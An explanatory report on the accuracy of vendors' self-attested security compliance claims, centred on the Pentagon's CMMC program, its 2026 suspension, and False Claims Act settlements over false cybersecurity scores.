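# How Reliable Are Vendors' Own Security and Compliance Claims in Technology Procurement?

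## Compliance claims and how to measure their accuracy

A compliance claim is a vendor's statement that its product, systems or practices meet a requirement that someone else has set. Governments and companies routinely receive such claims when they buy software, hardware and online services. For example, a cloud provider states that it encrypts its customers' data, a defense contractor files a score for its network security, or a software maker signs a form about how it writes its code. Public buyers have begun to ask AI developers for comparable statements about the safety of their models. Buyers rely partly on these claims when deciding whether to spend money and, often, whether to hand over sensitive data.

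The requirement is usually a list of controls, which are specific safeguards such as multifactor authentication (a login that takes more than a password). One widely used list, NIST SP 800-171 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has 110 controls for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that law or policy still protects.

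The vendor's signed statement is called an attestation. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* uses an international standard's definition of an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. When the vendor makes the statement about itself, without an outside check, it is a self-attestation. The definition assumes a demonstration has taken place, but a vendor can sign without one. An overclaim is a claim of more compliance than a later check finds, whether the cause is error, carelessness or fraud.

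### Why buyers take the vendor's word

Most buyers have few people qualified to inspect a vendor's systems and interpret the evidence. NIST recommends that federal agencies buying software accept self-attestation unless the risk calls for more. It also advises them not to usually ask for raw evidence, such as vulnerability scans of a particular release. Those records show one small part of the vendor's work at one moment and take considerable expertise to interpret. They also often contain trade secrets or details useful to an attacker, which the agency would then have to protect. Asking for more evidence may also raise the price, since vendors can pass on their extra costs.

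Private buyers face a similar problem. *No Silver Bullet* (2025) is an interview study of how small and medium Danish firms demonstrate secure software development to business customers. Participants called security tests promising but costly, and said the results soon go out of date because a new vulnerability can appear shortly after the test. Customers therefore rely on questionnaires and audit reports, and many stop asking once they see the name of an established auditing firm.

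The number of vendors also makes their claims hard to verify. The Department of Defense's rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment, while the department's own assessors had by then examined 357 entities. Outside assessors could fill that gap, but suppliers bear the expense, and some may leave defense work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes the July 2026 suspension to government research suggesting that the policy would drive many businesses out of defense work. Self-assessments stayed in force, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

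Taking the vendor's word can be a sensible choice. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST guide, describes the choice as finding a "confidence point", where the agency weighs the likelihood and harm of non-conformity against the cost of proof to everyone involved. The guide offers questions rather than a formula, including whether the industry has a record of conforming, whether penalties deter, and how strongly the case calls for an independent checker. Its companion primer, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), says that buyers generally use a supplier's own declaration where non-conformity would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. Security claims fit the last condition poorly, because recalling a product does not recover stolen files.

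### Four arrangements

In a self-attestation with no outside review, the vendor gathers and judges the evidence and signs the claim, and the buyer keeps it on file. Answers to customers' security questionnaires often work this way. If an answer is wrong, the vendor risks losing the customer and perhaps facing a contract dispute, but no official is in place to penalize it.

A self-attestation backed by legal penalties follows the same procedure as one without them, often with the same person signing, but a false statement carries a greater legal risk. In the United States, much of that risk comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. The strength of the deterrent depends on how likely a false claim is to be discovered and proved. Suppose that a vendor would pay $2 million if it lost a case, that one in twenty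 false claims is discovered, and that half of those cases succeed. The expected penalty is $2 million × 0.05 × 0.5, or $50,000. If the missing controls would cost $300,000 to install, the expected penalty alone does not make installing them cheaper than lying, though reputation and conscience may still keep the vendor honest. Penalties also do little to prevent false claims that a vendor sincerely believes.

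Requiring a signature may itself have some effect. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports on an industry workshop where some participants said that security becomes a matter for top management when a chief executive has to sign a statement about software development. Others objected that the executive signs only "to the best of" his or her knowledge, which leaves room for interpretation.

In a third-party assessment, an outside firm examines the evidence and issues a report or certificate. The vendor usually chooses and pays that firm. SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a service company's controls, work this way, as does much of the testing behind FedRAMP, the US government's authorization program for cloud services. The assessor gains nothing from the sale of the product, but it does have a financial interest in the assessment, as a NIST presentation on conformity assessment notes.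 An assessor known for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one. Programs try to limit this problem through conflict-of-interest rules and accreditation, in which another body checks the assessor's competence and impartiality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of AI companies, likewise defines independence as requiring careful management of such conflicts.

In a government assessment, the buyer's own officials or an inspector general check the vendor, and the vendor does not pay them. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the government's findings prevail when they differ from a defense contractor's self-assessment or a paid assessor's result. But officials can assess only a small fraction of vendors.

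Who checks a compliance claim and how thoroughly they check it are separate questions. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a confidence level to each kind of score. A contractor's own score gets "Low" because the contractor generated it. A score gets "Medium" when trained officials have read the contractor's security plan and looked for descriptions that do not meet the requirements. It gets "High" only when officials have also verified the controls, for instance by reviewing recent scan results or watching a demonstration of the login system. An official who only reads a plan may well learn less than a paid assessor who tests the network.

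### How a claim comes to be wrong

Some vendors make false claims because they misread the standard. NIST SP 800-171 calls for validated encryption to protect the confidentiality of controlled unclassified information (CUI). A vendor that encrypts its data with an approved algorithm might reasonably think it complies, but its claim is false unless the software or hardware module that runs the algorithm has also passed a government validation program. Vague standards make such mistakes more likely. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that participants in a government workshop said agencies struggled with self-attestation because the federal framework for secure software offers guidelines without a discrete checklist.

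Other claims are true but narrower in scope than a buyer may assume, covering only certain systems, products or dates. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that meets a standard covering only the electrical safety of its cord but has a dangerous heating element. In software, a vendor might truthfully attest to the security of its main data center while its support staff keep copies of customer files on laptops outside the scope.

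A third way vendors can overstate compliance is by counting planned work as done, which is tempting when a contract is at stake. Under the Department of Defense methodology, multifactor authentication still counts as not implemented even if a contractor has completed 75 percent of the initial rollout and has a written plan for the rest.

A claim may also be correct when signed and wrong six months later. A merger can bring in another company's network, and a software update can invalidate an encryption module's official approval. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) advises that after a merger or similar change, a defense contractor's responsible official should seek a new assessment instead of filing the annual affirmation. Software updates are less clear-cut. Under the Pentagon's methodology, an assessor should score the encryption control as implemented if the contractor has addressed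 the lapse in a proper plan, so a network that passes under that rule could fail under a stricter one.

A careless signer signs without checking the claim. Checking can take a lot of work. One panelist at the 2025 industry workshop had tried to attest to a software build system that had been running for over 30 years, and described collecting the documents as a nightmare. A busy executive may accept a colleague's assurance instead. The remaining case is fraud, in which the signer knows the statement is false.

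An assessor who finds a control missing seldom learns whether the person who signed the claim lied or misunderstood, because the network looks the same either way. Establishing intent takes emails and witnesses, so evidence about fraud comes mostly from courts and evidence about accuracy mostly from audits.

### Two measures of accuracy

The simpler measure is the error rate, the share of vendors found non-compliant among those that claimed compliance and were later checked. It excludes vendors that admitted a shortfall and vendors that nobody checked. It is easy to compare across industries, but it is crude because it ignores the size of the shortfall. Under a standard with 110 controls, a vendor that misses one control counts the same as a vendor that misses ninety.

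When vendors report a numerical score, the score gap, which is the claimed score minus the assessed score, shows how much they overstated or understated their compliance. The Pentagon's scale starts at 110 and subtracts five, three or one points for each missing control, depending on how much damage its absence could do, so the lowest possible score is −203. Suppose a contractor claims 110, but officials find that multifactor authentication covers only remote and privileged users (minus 3), that the encryption lacks validation (minus 3), and that the network does not limit access to authorized users (minus 5). The assessed score is 99 and the gap is 11 points.

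A gap can also be negative. A company that bans wireless connections might mark the control on authorizing wireless access as "not implemented" and lose five points, though an assessor would normally deduct nothing. Underclaims like this offset overclaims, so an average gap near zero does not prove that individual scores are accurate.

Both measures use the later check as the standard of truth, but that check is only an approximation. A superficial check misses faults and makes claims look more accurate than they are. A check two years after the signature also picks up changes since then, which makes the original claims look less accurate than they were.

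### What different observers would conclude

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 vendors attest that they meet a standard, and 300 of them are wrong, meaning that a thorough check would find at least one control missing. Of the 300, 240 are mistaken or careless and 60 know that their claim is false. The true error rate is 30 percent, and the table shows how it would appear to different observers.

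| How vendors come to the observer's notice | Vendors seen | Wrong claims among them | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, everyone cooperates | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Random sample, some vendors withdraw | 85 | 18 | 21% |
| Audits of suspicious firms | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Court cases | 6 | 6 | 100% |

A random sample gives roughly the right error rate, subject to chance. If 30 percent of claims are wrong, about 95 percent of random samples of 100 would contain between 21 and 39 wrong claims, so one such sample can distinguish a 30 percent error rate from a 5 percent rate but not from a 25 percent rate. The sample also has to stay random. The table's second row assumes that 12 of the 30 vendors with wrong claims, and 3 of the other 70, give up the contract when they hear that an assessor is coming, which lowers the measured rate. Faulty checks lower it too. Assessors who spot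 only four in five wrong claims would report 24 percent.

Targeted audits start from complaints, breaches or scores that look too good. In the example, the agency uses these signals to choose 100 vendors, 80 of the 300 with wrong claims and 20 of the 700 with correct ones. This is a good use of its time, since a random sample of 100 would catch only about 30 wrong claims. But applying the 80 percent error rate among audited vendors to all 1,000 would give 800 wrong claims, when there are actually 300. From these audits alone, the agency can conclude only that at least 80 claims are wrong and at least 20 are right, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent.

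Audit programs can also choose firms by importance, which makes it hard to tell whether the results make vendors as a whole look better or worse than they are. The Department of Defense says its assessors set priorities based on mission-critical programs, cyber threats and incidents, and requests from its leadership. Following up on incidents probably selects weaker firms, but concentrating on the largest contractors may select stronger ones, since they have bigger security staffs.

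Court cases are the hardest to generalize from. If insiders or investigators bring 6 of the 60 dishonest vendors to a judgment or settlement, every claim in the observer's file will be false, but only because of how the cases were selected. Dividing the 6 cases by the 1,000 vendors gives 0.6 percent, a fiftieth of the true rate. The cases also mislead about causes. All six vendors knew their claims were false, so the observer would attribute false claims to dishonesty, although four in five of the wrong claims came from vendors that did not know. Court files do give details of how a particular company came to sign a false statement, which audits rarely supply.

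### What a survey of vendors' confidence can show

Trade surveys often ask vendors how confident they are that they comply. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two such surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which sell compliance products and services to defense contractors. These surveys can show what vendors believe and which controls they find difficult. They can also show whether vendors' confidence is changing, as long as similar vendors answer each time.

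A survey of vendors' confidence cannot show how many of their claims are correct. In the example of 1,000 vendors, suppose 700 make correct claims, 240 are honestly mistaken and 60 are dishonest. If 90 percent of the first group, 80 percent of the second and all of the third say they are confident, the survey finds 882 confident vendors, or 88 percent. If the number of wrong claims fell from 300 to 100, with the same proportions of mistaken and dishonest vendors, the survey would find 89 percent. The result barely changes because people who are honestly wrong feel much like people who are right.

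Anonymous surveys measure accuracy better when they ask specific questions. If a vendor has attested that it meets all 110 controls but reports in one that it has no written security plan, it has admitted an overclaim, and it had little reason to invent the fault. Counting these admissions gives a minimum number of wrong claims among respondents. The count misses vendors who misread the standard, since they do not know their claims are wrong.

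## Defense contractors' self-assessed security scores

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Since 2017 the department has required companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) to meet the 110 security controls of NIST SP 800-171, and for most of that time it took their word that they did. Contractors now also have to score their own compliance, and auditors have inspected some of their networks. Few other markets give outsiders as good a chance to compare vendors' security claims with their actual security.

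### Working out the score

A contractor first decides which of its computers, accounts and rooms handle controlled unclassified information (CUI), since the score covers only those. It also needs a written system security plan, which describes the network and how the company meets each requirement. Without a plan, the Pentagon's method produces no score.

The contractor then starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it has not met. Forty-four requirements are worth five points each, fourteen are worth three and fifty-one are worth one. The last requirement is the plan itself. A company with only a plan would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible. Partial work earns credit only for multifactor authentication and validated encryption, where a halfway stage loses three points instead of five.

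A hypothetical machine shop with 40 employees makes brackets for a missile program and keeps the drawings on its own server. The owner and a part-time IT manager find nine possible shortfalls. The table shows how a strict assessor would score them and how an optimistic owner might.

| Requirement | What the shop has | Strict | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for vulnerabilities | An outside IT company scans "when needed" and keeps no records | −5 | 0 |
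| Keep logs of system activity | Logs from the firewall only | −5 | 0 |
| Be able to handle a security incident | No plan and no assigned staff | −5 | −5 |
| Multifactor authentication | Remote users and administrators only | −3 | −3 |
| Validated encryption | An approved algorithm in an unvalidated product | −3 | 0 |
| Assess risk periodically | One assessment, four years ago | −3 | 0 |
| Lock idle screens | No setting enforced | −1 | −1 |
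| Enforce password complexity | No setting enforced | −1 | −1 |
| Test the incident response | Never | −1 | −1 |
| **Score** | | **83** | **99** |

The owner can reach 99 without lying if she assumes that the IT company scans regularly, that firewall logs are enough, that an approved algorithm satisfies the encryption rule and that an old risk assessment still counts. Busy people make assumptions like these, and together the four add 16 points to her score.

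The difference also affects whether the shop can bid. Under the department's 2024 rule, a company that must meet all 110 requirements can qualify conditionally with 88 points if it fixes the rest within 180 days. It can postpone only one-point requirements and the validation of its encryption. With an honest score of 83, the shop falls short of 88 and must meet five larger requirements before it qualifies, whereas a score of 99 would clear the threshold and leave two.

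The contractor files its total score, but not its 110 answers, in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a database that Pentagon contracting officers consult. An officer who sees a 99 therefore cannot tell which controls are missing. A senior company official must then affirm that the company meets the requirements, and do so again every year. A knowingly false affirmation can bring liability under the False Claims Act.

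### The three CMMC levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program determines who checks the score. The department began it in 2020, after its Inspector General found that contractors were not consistently protecting CUI, and simplified it after small businesses complained about cost and complexity. For most contractors, the program added no new controls but required proof that they had installed the existing ones.

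| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor, or an outside firm if the CUI is defense-related, every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

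The office buying the goods or services chooses the level. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, authorizes the outside firms that do Level 2 assessments, under a contract for which the Pentagon pays nothing. Level 3 assessors come from the government's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the agency that manages defense contracts. DIBCAC also assesses the outside firms before they can assess anyone else.

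The department planned to phase this in over three years. Phase I, which began on November 10, 2025, relied on self-assessments. Phase II would have required outside assessments for many contracts from November 10, 2026, with Level 3 assessments following a year later. The department suspended Phase II in July 2026, so the system still relies mostly on contractors' self-assessments.

### What auditors found on the networks

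The best-known check, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), predates these scores. Auditors chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth $1 million or more, but not at random. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no contract involving CUI, or it kept the CUI on government-supplied networks. They found deficiencies at all nine that remained. They also visited a tenth company, outside the sample, because an earlier audit had found weaknesses there.

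The faults were mostly basic and included missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities, poorly protected removable drives, and access that did not match an employee's duties. In the nine-out-of-nine result, a company with one of these faults counts the same as a company with most of them.

All nine audited companies had deficiencies, but they may not be representative of all 12,075. If the auditors had chosen the nine at random, the result would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 72 percent of comparable contractors had deficiencies. They did not, so that figure is only a rough guide. The sample also excluded every company whose contracts were below $1 million, and those companies probably have fewer security staff.

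Part of the disagreement was about the standard. The Inspector General wanted the department to make contractors use passwords of at least 15 characters and lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The department's deputy chief information officer refused, saying that federal rules on CUI did not allow the department to require more than the rules already did. A contractor could therefore fall short of what the auditors thought prudent without breaking its contract. This does not excuse missing multifactor authentication, which the standard plainly requires.

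The 17 dropped companies also show that contracting offices did not always know which of their contractors held CUI. The offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract. A buyer that does not know which vendors must make security claims can hardly check those claims.

In a second audit, in 2022, the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the NIST standards, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Together the two audits found 19 failures out of 19, so full compliance was not normal, but they give only a weak estimate of how rare it was.

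Neither result measures the gap between contractors' self-assessed scores and the scores assessors give them. The 2019 audit could not have measured it, because contractors at that time claimed compliance simply by accepting a contract that required it. DIBCAC could measure it now by comparing its own score for each company it assesses with the one in SPRS. GAO's 2026 report contains no such comparison, which would be more useful than all the surveys described below, even if the Pentagon published only averages by year and company size. Readers would still need to know when each contractor last updated its filing, because a company that hears an assessor is coming can correct its score first, making the gap look smaller than it was when the contract was signed.

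### What contractors say about their own scores

Most of the published numbers come from companies that sell compliance services. CyberSheath, which manages security for defense contractors, has surveyed them repeatedly. Its respondents' mean score rose from about −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026. Over the last two of those years, the share with high confidence in their own score fell from 94 percent to 65 percent. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, noted that contractors were doubting their scores even though the scores had never been higher.

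A mean score of +51 is 59 points below the maximum of 110. Even if every missing control were worth five points, the average respondent would be missing about twelve. Many contractors are evidently willing to report that they do not meet a standard that has bound them since 2017. An audit that only counts non-compliant companies would include all of these contractors, even though they did not overclaim in SPRS.

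The 76-point rise is harder to interpret. Some of it is probably real, as companies bought the missing tools before the November 2026 deadline. Some may come from more generous marking as scores began to matter for contracts, or from a different mix of respondents. The drop in confidence is consistent with either real improvement or generous marking. A company that reads the requirements closely for the first time may fix several problems and also discover that its earlier answers were guesses, in which case the 65 percent confidence figure is more realistic. A company that raised its score from 83 to 99 by marking itself more generously may also doubt the result.

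CyberSheath also found that 63 percent of respondents who had been through a third-party assessment passed the first time. These companies were assessed before the government generally required it and presumably thought they were ready. That 37 percent of them failed the first time suggests that sincere confidence is a poor guide to whether a company will pass, and companies that had put off the assessment would probably have done worse. The figure is self-reported, though, and companies that failed have some reason not to answer.

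Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive files, found in its 2026 survey that 96 percent of contractors were confident. This could be consistent with CyberSheath's 65 percent. If 65 of 100 contractors were highly confident, 31 fairly confident and 4 not confident, a survey that counted only the top answer would report 65 percent, and one that counted the top two would report 96 percent. The results may also depend on what contractors were confident about, since a security manager can be sure that the company is basically compliant and still doubt that its score is exactly right. Kovacs saw the two surveys as consistent, with contractors' confidence exceeding their ability to prove compliance.

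Both companies get more business when contractors worry about a gap between what they believe and what they can show. The audits therefore deserve more weight, but the companies' numbers are still worth considering. The rise in scores is not an obviously convenient finding for a firm that sells help with raising them.

### Checking the assessors

If self-assessments are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to use outside assessors, but the results then depend heavily on who those assessors are. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023, again without selecting them at random. A candidate firm has to meet 12 requirements, and the auditors were satisfied on ten of them.

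The failures were mainly in verifying people. The program at that time required each firm to have a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. For four of the firms, the Cyber AB had not verified that the quality lead was certified. Its chief executive said it did not strictly enforce the rule, because it did not think the job needed technical skills, and the Pentagon had only communicated the rule verbally. To confirm that people were on a firm's staff, the Cyber AB asked for their business email addresses and accepted any that matched the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that a former employee whose account had not been deleted would also pass this check. The Cyber AB could not produce signed agreements and codes of conduct for two firms, and its chief executive thought they might have been lost in a move to a new computer system.

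The audit showed that the government had weak grounds for believing the firms were good at assessing networks, though it did not show that they were bad at it. The auditors blamed the Pentagon's lack of any quality assurance process. The Pentagon had planned to rely on the Cyber AB's own accreditation under an international standard. Officials only partly agreed with the ten recommendations, and five remained unresolved when the report came out.

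The auditors also watched the government's own assessors, DIBCAC, evaluate three candidate firms, and agreed with all but two of their decisions. Both disagreements concerned a control that tells organizations to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity. One candidate had two employees and regularly looked for unused accounts, but had never defined the period. DIBCAC reasoned that a company of two would hardly need one. The other disabled individual accounts after 90 days but had no rule for shared accounts, which DIBCAC had long regarded as forbidden. The Inspector General replied that the standard does not depend on a company's size and that no Pentagon guidance bans shared accounts. Since a candidate had to meet all 110 requirements, both should have failed.

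This control is worth one point on the Pentagon's scale. The two sets of government experts differed by only that one point, 109 against 110, but they disagreed about whether two of the three companies passed. The 19-out-of-19 result is also a pass-or-fail count.

By December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and the program had 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom were qualified to lead an assessment. In March 2026, GAO judged that the Pentagon's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy but were weak on planning for factors outside its control, above all the possibility that the private market would supply too few assessors. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had not assessed such factors because they could not control them, and that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose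 of verifying contractors' security. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for these risks.

It is unclear whether there was a real shortage of assessors. The Pentagon expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside assessment. Over the three-year cycle, that is about 2,800 assessments a year, or 30 for each assessment firm and fewer than ten for each lead assessor, which seems manageable. But GAO estimates that small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry. If they needed outside assessments in proportion to their numbers, each lead assessor would face nearly 40 a year, and the first assessments would not be spread evenly over the cycle. The Pentagon expected most small businesses to stop at Level 1, which doesn't require an outside assessment, so the true load was probably somewhere in between. GAO's complaint was that nobody had worked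 out what it was.

### The July 2026 suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase II and the later phases of CMMC. It told contracting officers to remove outside assessments at Level 2 and DIBCAC assessments at Level 3 from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The duty to protect CUI did not change. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, said in a release that it would enforce NIST SP 800-171 through self-assessments in the meantime. It also kept the option of selected government checks.

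The department bases its case on the program's effect on small suppliers. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, told contractors that compliance costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" were driving newcomers and small businesses away from defense work, MeriTalk reported. The head of the Small Business Administration called the program an "untenable barrier".

CSIS separates the cost of being assessed from the cost of the security itself, which this argument tends to combine. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that goes to the assessment firm, and the rest is the company's own preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration's estimate of the total cost of compliance is as high as $594,000. Most of the difference is spending on security, such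 as new login tools, encryption, a separate network for CUI and people to run them. Companies that hold CUI have been required to have that security since 2017, with or without an outside assessment.

This considerably weakens the case for the suspension. Dropping the outside assessment saves a compliant company at most $102,000, and probably less, because an honest self-assessment also takes preparation. A company can save the larger sum only by leaving out controls that its contract requires. If Phase II cost half a million dollars because suppliers faced an outside assessor, many of them had been signing contracts they were not fulfilling.

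This argument does not apply to some small businesses, though. Large contractors have been imposing Level 2 on subcontractors that currently handle no CUI, in case they need it later. For those companies, the controls are a new expense rather than an overdue one. Timing also hurts small companies, because a firm seeking its first defense contract has to pay for the network and the assessment before it has any defense revenue. CSIS suggests federal loans and clearer limits on when a large contractor may demand Level 2, which would both address these problems while keeping the assessments.

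Defenders of the program focus on what the Pentagon loses. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who ran the program in its early years, argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) points out that a self-assessment is not an independent check. The Cyber AB, whose authorized firms stood to gain most from Phase II, told the Pentagon that a private assessment market is the opposite of bureaucracy, but it supported cutting duplicate paperwork and reducing inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. Government spot checks will not replace independent assessments, since DIBCAC can reach only a small fraction of contractors.

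Lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, warn that the pause may increase contractors' exposure under the False Claims Act. A contractor that assessed itself has only its own statement, with an official's name on it, and cannot point to an assessor who examined its network and agreed.

The unpublished DIBCAC comparison would help answer this question. If filed scores are usually within a few points of assessed ones, then $102,000 per small company is a high price for confirming them, and the Pentagon was right to stop. If the typical gap is 50 points, the Pentagon has given up its main way of finding out which suppliers are exposed. The audits suggest the gap is large, but they are old and small, and the officials who wrote the suspension memo had access to better evidence than the public does.

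### Where the reform stands

The Pentagon set up a task force to review the program within 60 days and issued a request for information titled "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the Defense Industrial Base". It asked companies for their views on topics including "optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. In September Davies said the department was working through more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That majority is weak evidence of what contractors in general think, because companies chose whether to reply and the request's title implied that the program needed reform. Davies also said the program should depend less on assessments that capture a single moment.

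The detailed responses gave the Pentagon's argument less support. *CMMC Pause*, security company Hive Systems' account of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Some respondents objected to the cost of outside assessments. Others complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Those burdens come from the standard itself, so removing outside assessments would not eliminate them.

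Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) covered the short- and medium-term options that the task force set out in late October. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, different deadlines for fixing gaps, and a move to the newer revision of NIST SP 800-171. Clearer marking would address a fault that the Inspector General reported in 2019, and more consistent guidance might have prevented the dispute over inactive accounts. Moving to the new revision would itself cause some delay, because the bodies that train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams.

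A narrower restart of Phase II, the option most relevant to accuracy, would bring back mandatory outside assessments for some contractors. At the end of October 2026, the department had not adopted it or set a new date.

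## False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity

While outside assessments are suspended, the False Claims Act is the main legal pressure on defense contractors to file honest security scores. The Act dates from 1863 and covers all government suppliers. On October 6, 2021, the Justice Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the Act against contractors that knowingly supply deficient cybersecurity, misrepresent their security practices or fail to report breaches. By September 2026 the department had settled about 17 of these cases for a total of roughly $75 million. It has stopped using the initiative's name, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), but still brings the cases.

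### What the government has to prove

The Act penalizes anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement material to one. A claim is any request for government money, including a monthly invoice. A false security score can be a false statement material to an invoice, though the score itself is not a request for money. The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) against the Georgia Institute of Technology quotes the statute and relies on both provisions.

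An invoice can be false even when the goods arrived and worked. Each Georgia Tech invoice carried a signed certification that the charges were in accordance with the award documents. The government argued that the certification was untrue because those documents required security controls that the laboratory lacked. If an invoice has no such certification, the government has to argue that it was misleading because it did not mention the missing controls. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), at least for invoices that make specific statements about what the supplier provided.

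Under the Act, "knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. The owner of the hypothetical machine shop assumed that her outside IT company scanned regularly for vulnerabilities. If she had good reason to think so, she made a mistake and is not liable under the Act. If the IT company had told her that it rarely scanned, she had actual knowledge. If she avoided asking because she feared the answer, she was deliberately ignorant. Mayer Brown warns that contractors also take a risk when they learn of an error later and do not promptly correct it.

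The false statement must also be material, which the Act defines as having "a natural tendency to influence" payment or being capable of influencing it. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court called this test demanding. It added that if the government pays in full despite knowing that a requirement was violated, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. For penalties assessed after February 12, 2024, the range was $13,946 to $27,894 per claim. The loss is hard to calculate in security cases. A contractor that ships defect-free brackets from an insecure network has delivered most of what the government paid for, and the missing security has no market price. The parties usually negotiate a restitution amount to represent the loss, then multiply it, typically by two.

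Most cases start when a whistleblower, whom the Act calls a relator, files a suit on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit sealed while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower can receive up to 30 percent of the recovery, and received about 15 to 23 percent in seven of the cybersecurity settlements. The defendant may also owe the whistleblower's legal costs. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace, the company agreed to pay its whistleblower $350,000 for these costs, on top of the $375,823 she received from the government.

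### Claimed scores beside assessed ones

Only two of the settlements give both the score the contractor filed and a score someone else calculated for the same company, and in both cases the two scores are far apart.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, won Navy contracts in March 2021 and November 2022 to support a property management program at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. In October 2021 it reported a perfect score of 110. The Pentagon's own assessors, DIBCAC, scored it at −170 in an assessment that Alston & Bird dates to February 2, 2024. The two scores are 280 points apart on a 313-point scale, so LOGZONE had controls worth only 33 points in place. Changes during the 28 months between the scores or strict marking could explain some of the difference, but neither comes close to explaining 280 points, and the hypothetical shop owner's generous assumptions added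 only 16.

The government alleged that LOGZONE billed the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it had not installed all the controls. The company received $682,193 over that period. It agreed to pay $507,144, and the government assessment had found the problem, according to the Justice Department's June 2026 release, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that $253,572 of this was restitution, so the settlement was twice the government's estimated loss. If the government had won at trial and proved the same loss, triple damages alone would have been $760,716, more than LOGZONE received under the contracts. LOGZONE did not admit liability.

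MORSECORP, a software developer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and the Air Force, filed a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the correct score was −142. The company did not update its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and the new score was still higher than the consultant's (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

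The evidence in this case is better than in most because MORSECORP admitted the facts. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, it also admitted that it had not fully installed the required controls between January 2018 and February 2023. Until January 2021 it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems, and it did not hold its email provider to the required federal standard. The admissions do not establish what the company believed when it filed the score of 104, which may have been a careless guess. That matters little after July 2022, because the company then had the consultant's score and still kept its own on file for eleven months. The company's head of security had sued in January 2023 (Foley, 2025) and received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

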